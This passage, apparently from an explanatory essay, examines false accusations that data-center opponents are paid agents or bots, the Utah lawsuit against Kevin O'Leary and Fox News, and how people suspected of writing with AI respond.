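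The evidence against the industry's side includes payments. The false-flag cases included influencer deals and a smear contractor, both connected to the pro-AI nonprofit Build American AI. The nonprofit's link to the menacing "John Doomer" account is less well documented.

None of this justifies assuming that a stranger who defends data centers is paid to do so. The 14% Annenberg found in favour amount to tens of millions of people, some of whom presumably want the jobs or the tax revenue. The payments show that paid advocacy happens on the industry's side too, but an offer letter or a contractor's invoice is better evidence of it than a post's writing style.

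### What happens to the people accused

In Utah, the accused became more outspoken. Alliance for a Better Utah made a fundraising video that mocked the claim and showed a hammer and sickle. KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* reports that the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo apologised the day after O'Leary's retraction. It says the Alliance, Elevate Strategies and two of the people O'Leary had named then sued him and the network over a "weekslong smear campaign". Fox says that it corrected the record on every programme involved. Meanwhile, O'Leary agreed to cut Stratos to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

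These political professionals had tax filings that contradicted the story, reporters who wanted to hear from them, and access to lawyers. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies could tell NPR that nobody paid her firm to make content, and NPR could look into it. If somebody replied "Chinese bot" under one of Ruth's posts, no reporter would call, and she would have nothing to sue over.

People whom readers accuse of writing with AI are in a similar position, and the best-known cases also involve writers with unusual resources. DeBoer could rebut the accusation against his essay to his own subscribers. Judges looked at the case of the prize-winning short story and still awarded its author the overall prize. Tunguz, the investor who blogs, kept publishing but changed how he wrote, adding odd punctuation to seem more human.

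It is harder to establish whether such accusations also make people post less. The most direct claim, which led to the Stack Overflow strike, came from the company behind the site. It argued that false positives were driving away genuine contributors. But the company had a commercial reason to want more answers on its site, and some people might have left because a chatbot now answered their questions.

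The data center polls can't show whether the accusations discourage people from speaking publicly either. Opposition kept rising while the accusations spread, but someone can oppose a project in a survey and still avoid posting about it because of the abuse. News coverage is biased toward people who fought back, since those who delete their posts after strangers call them bots are less likely to come to a reporter's attention.
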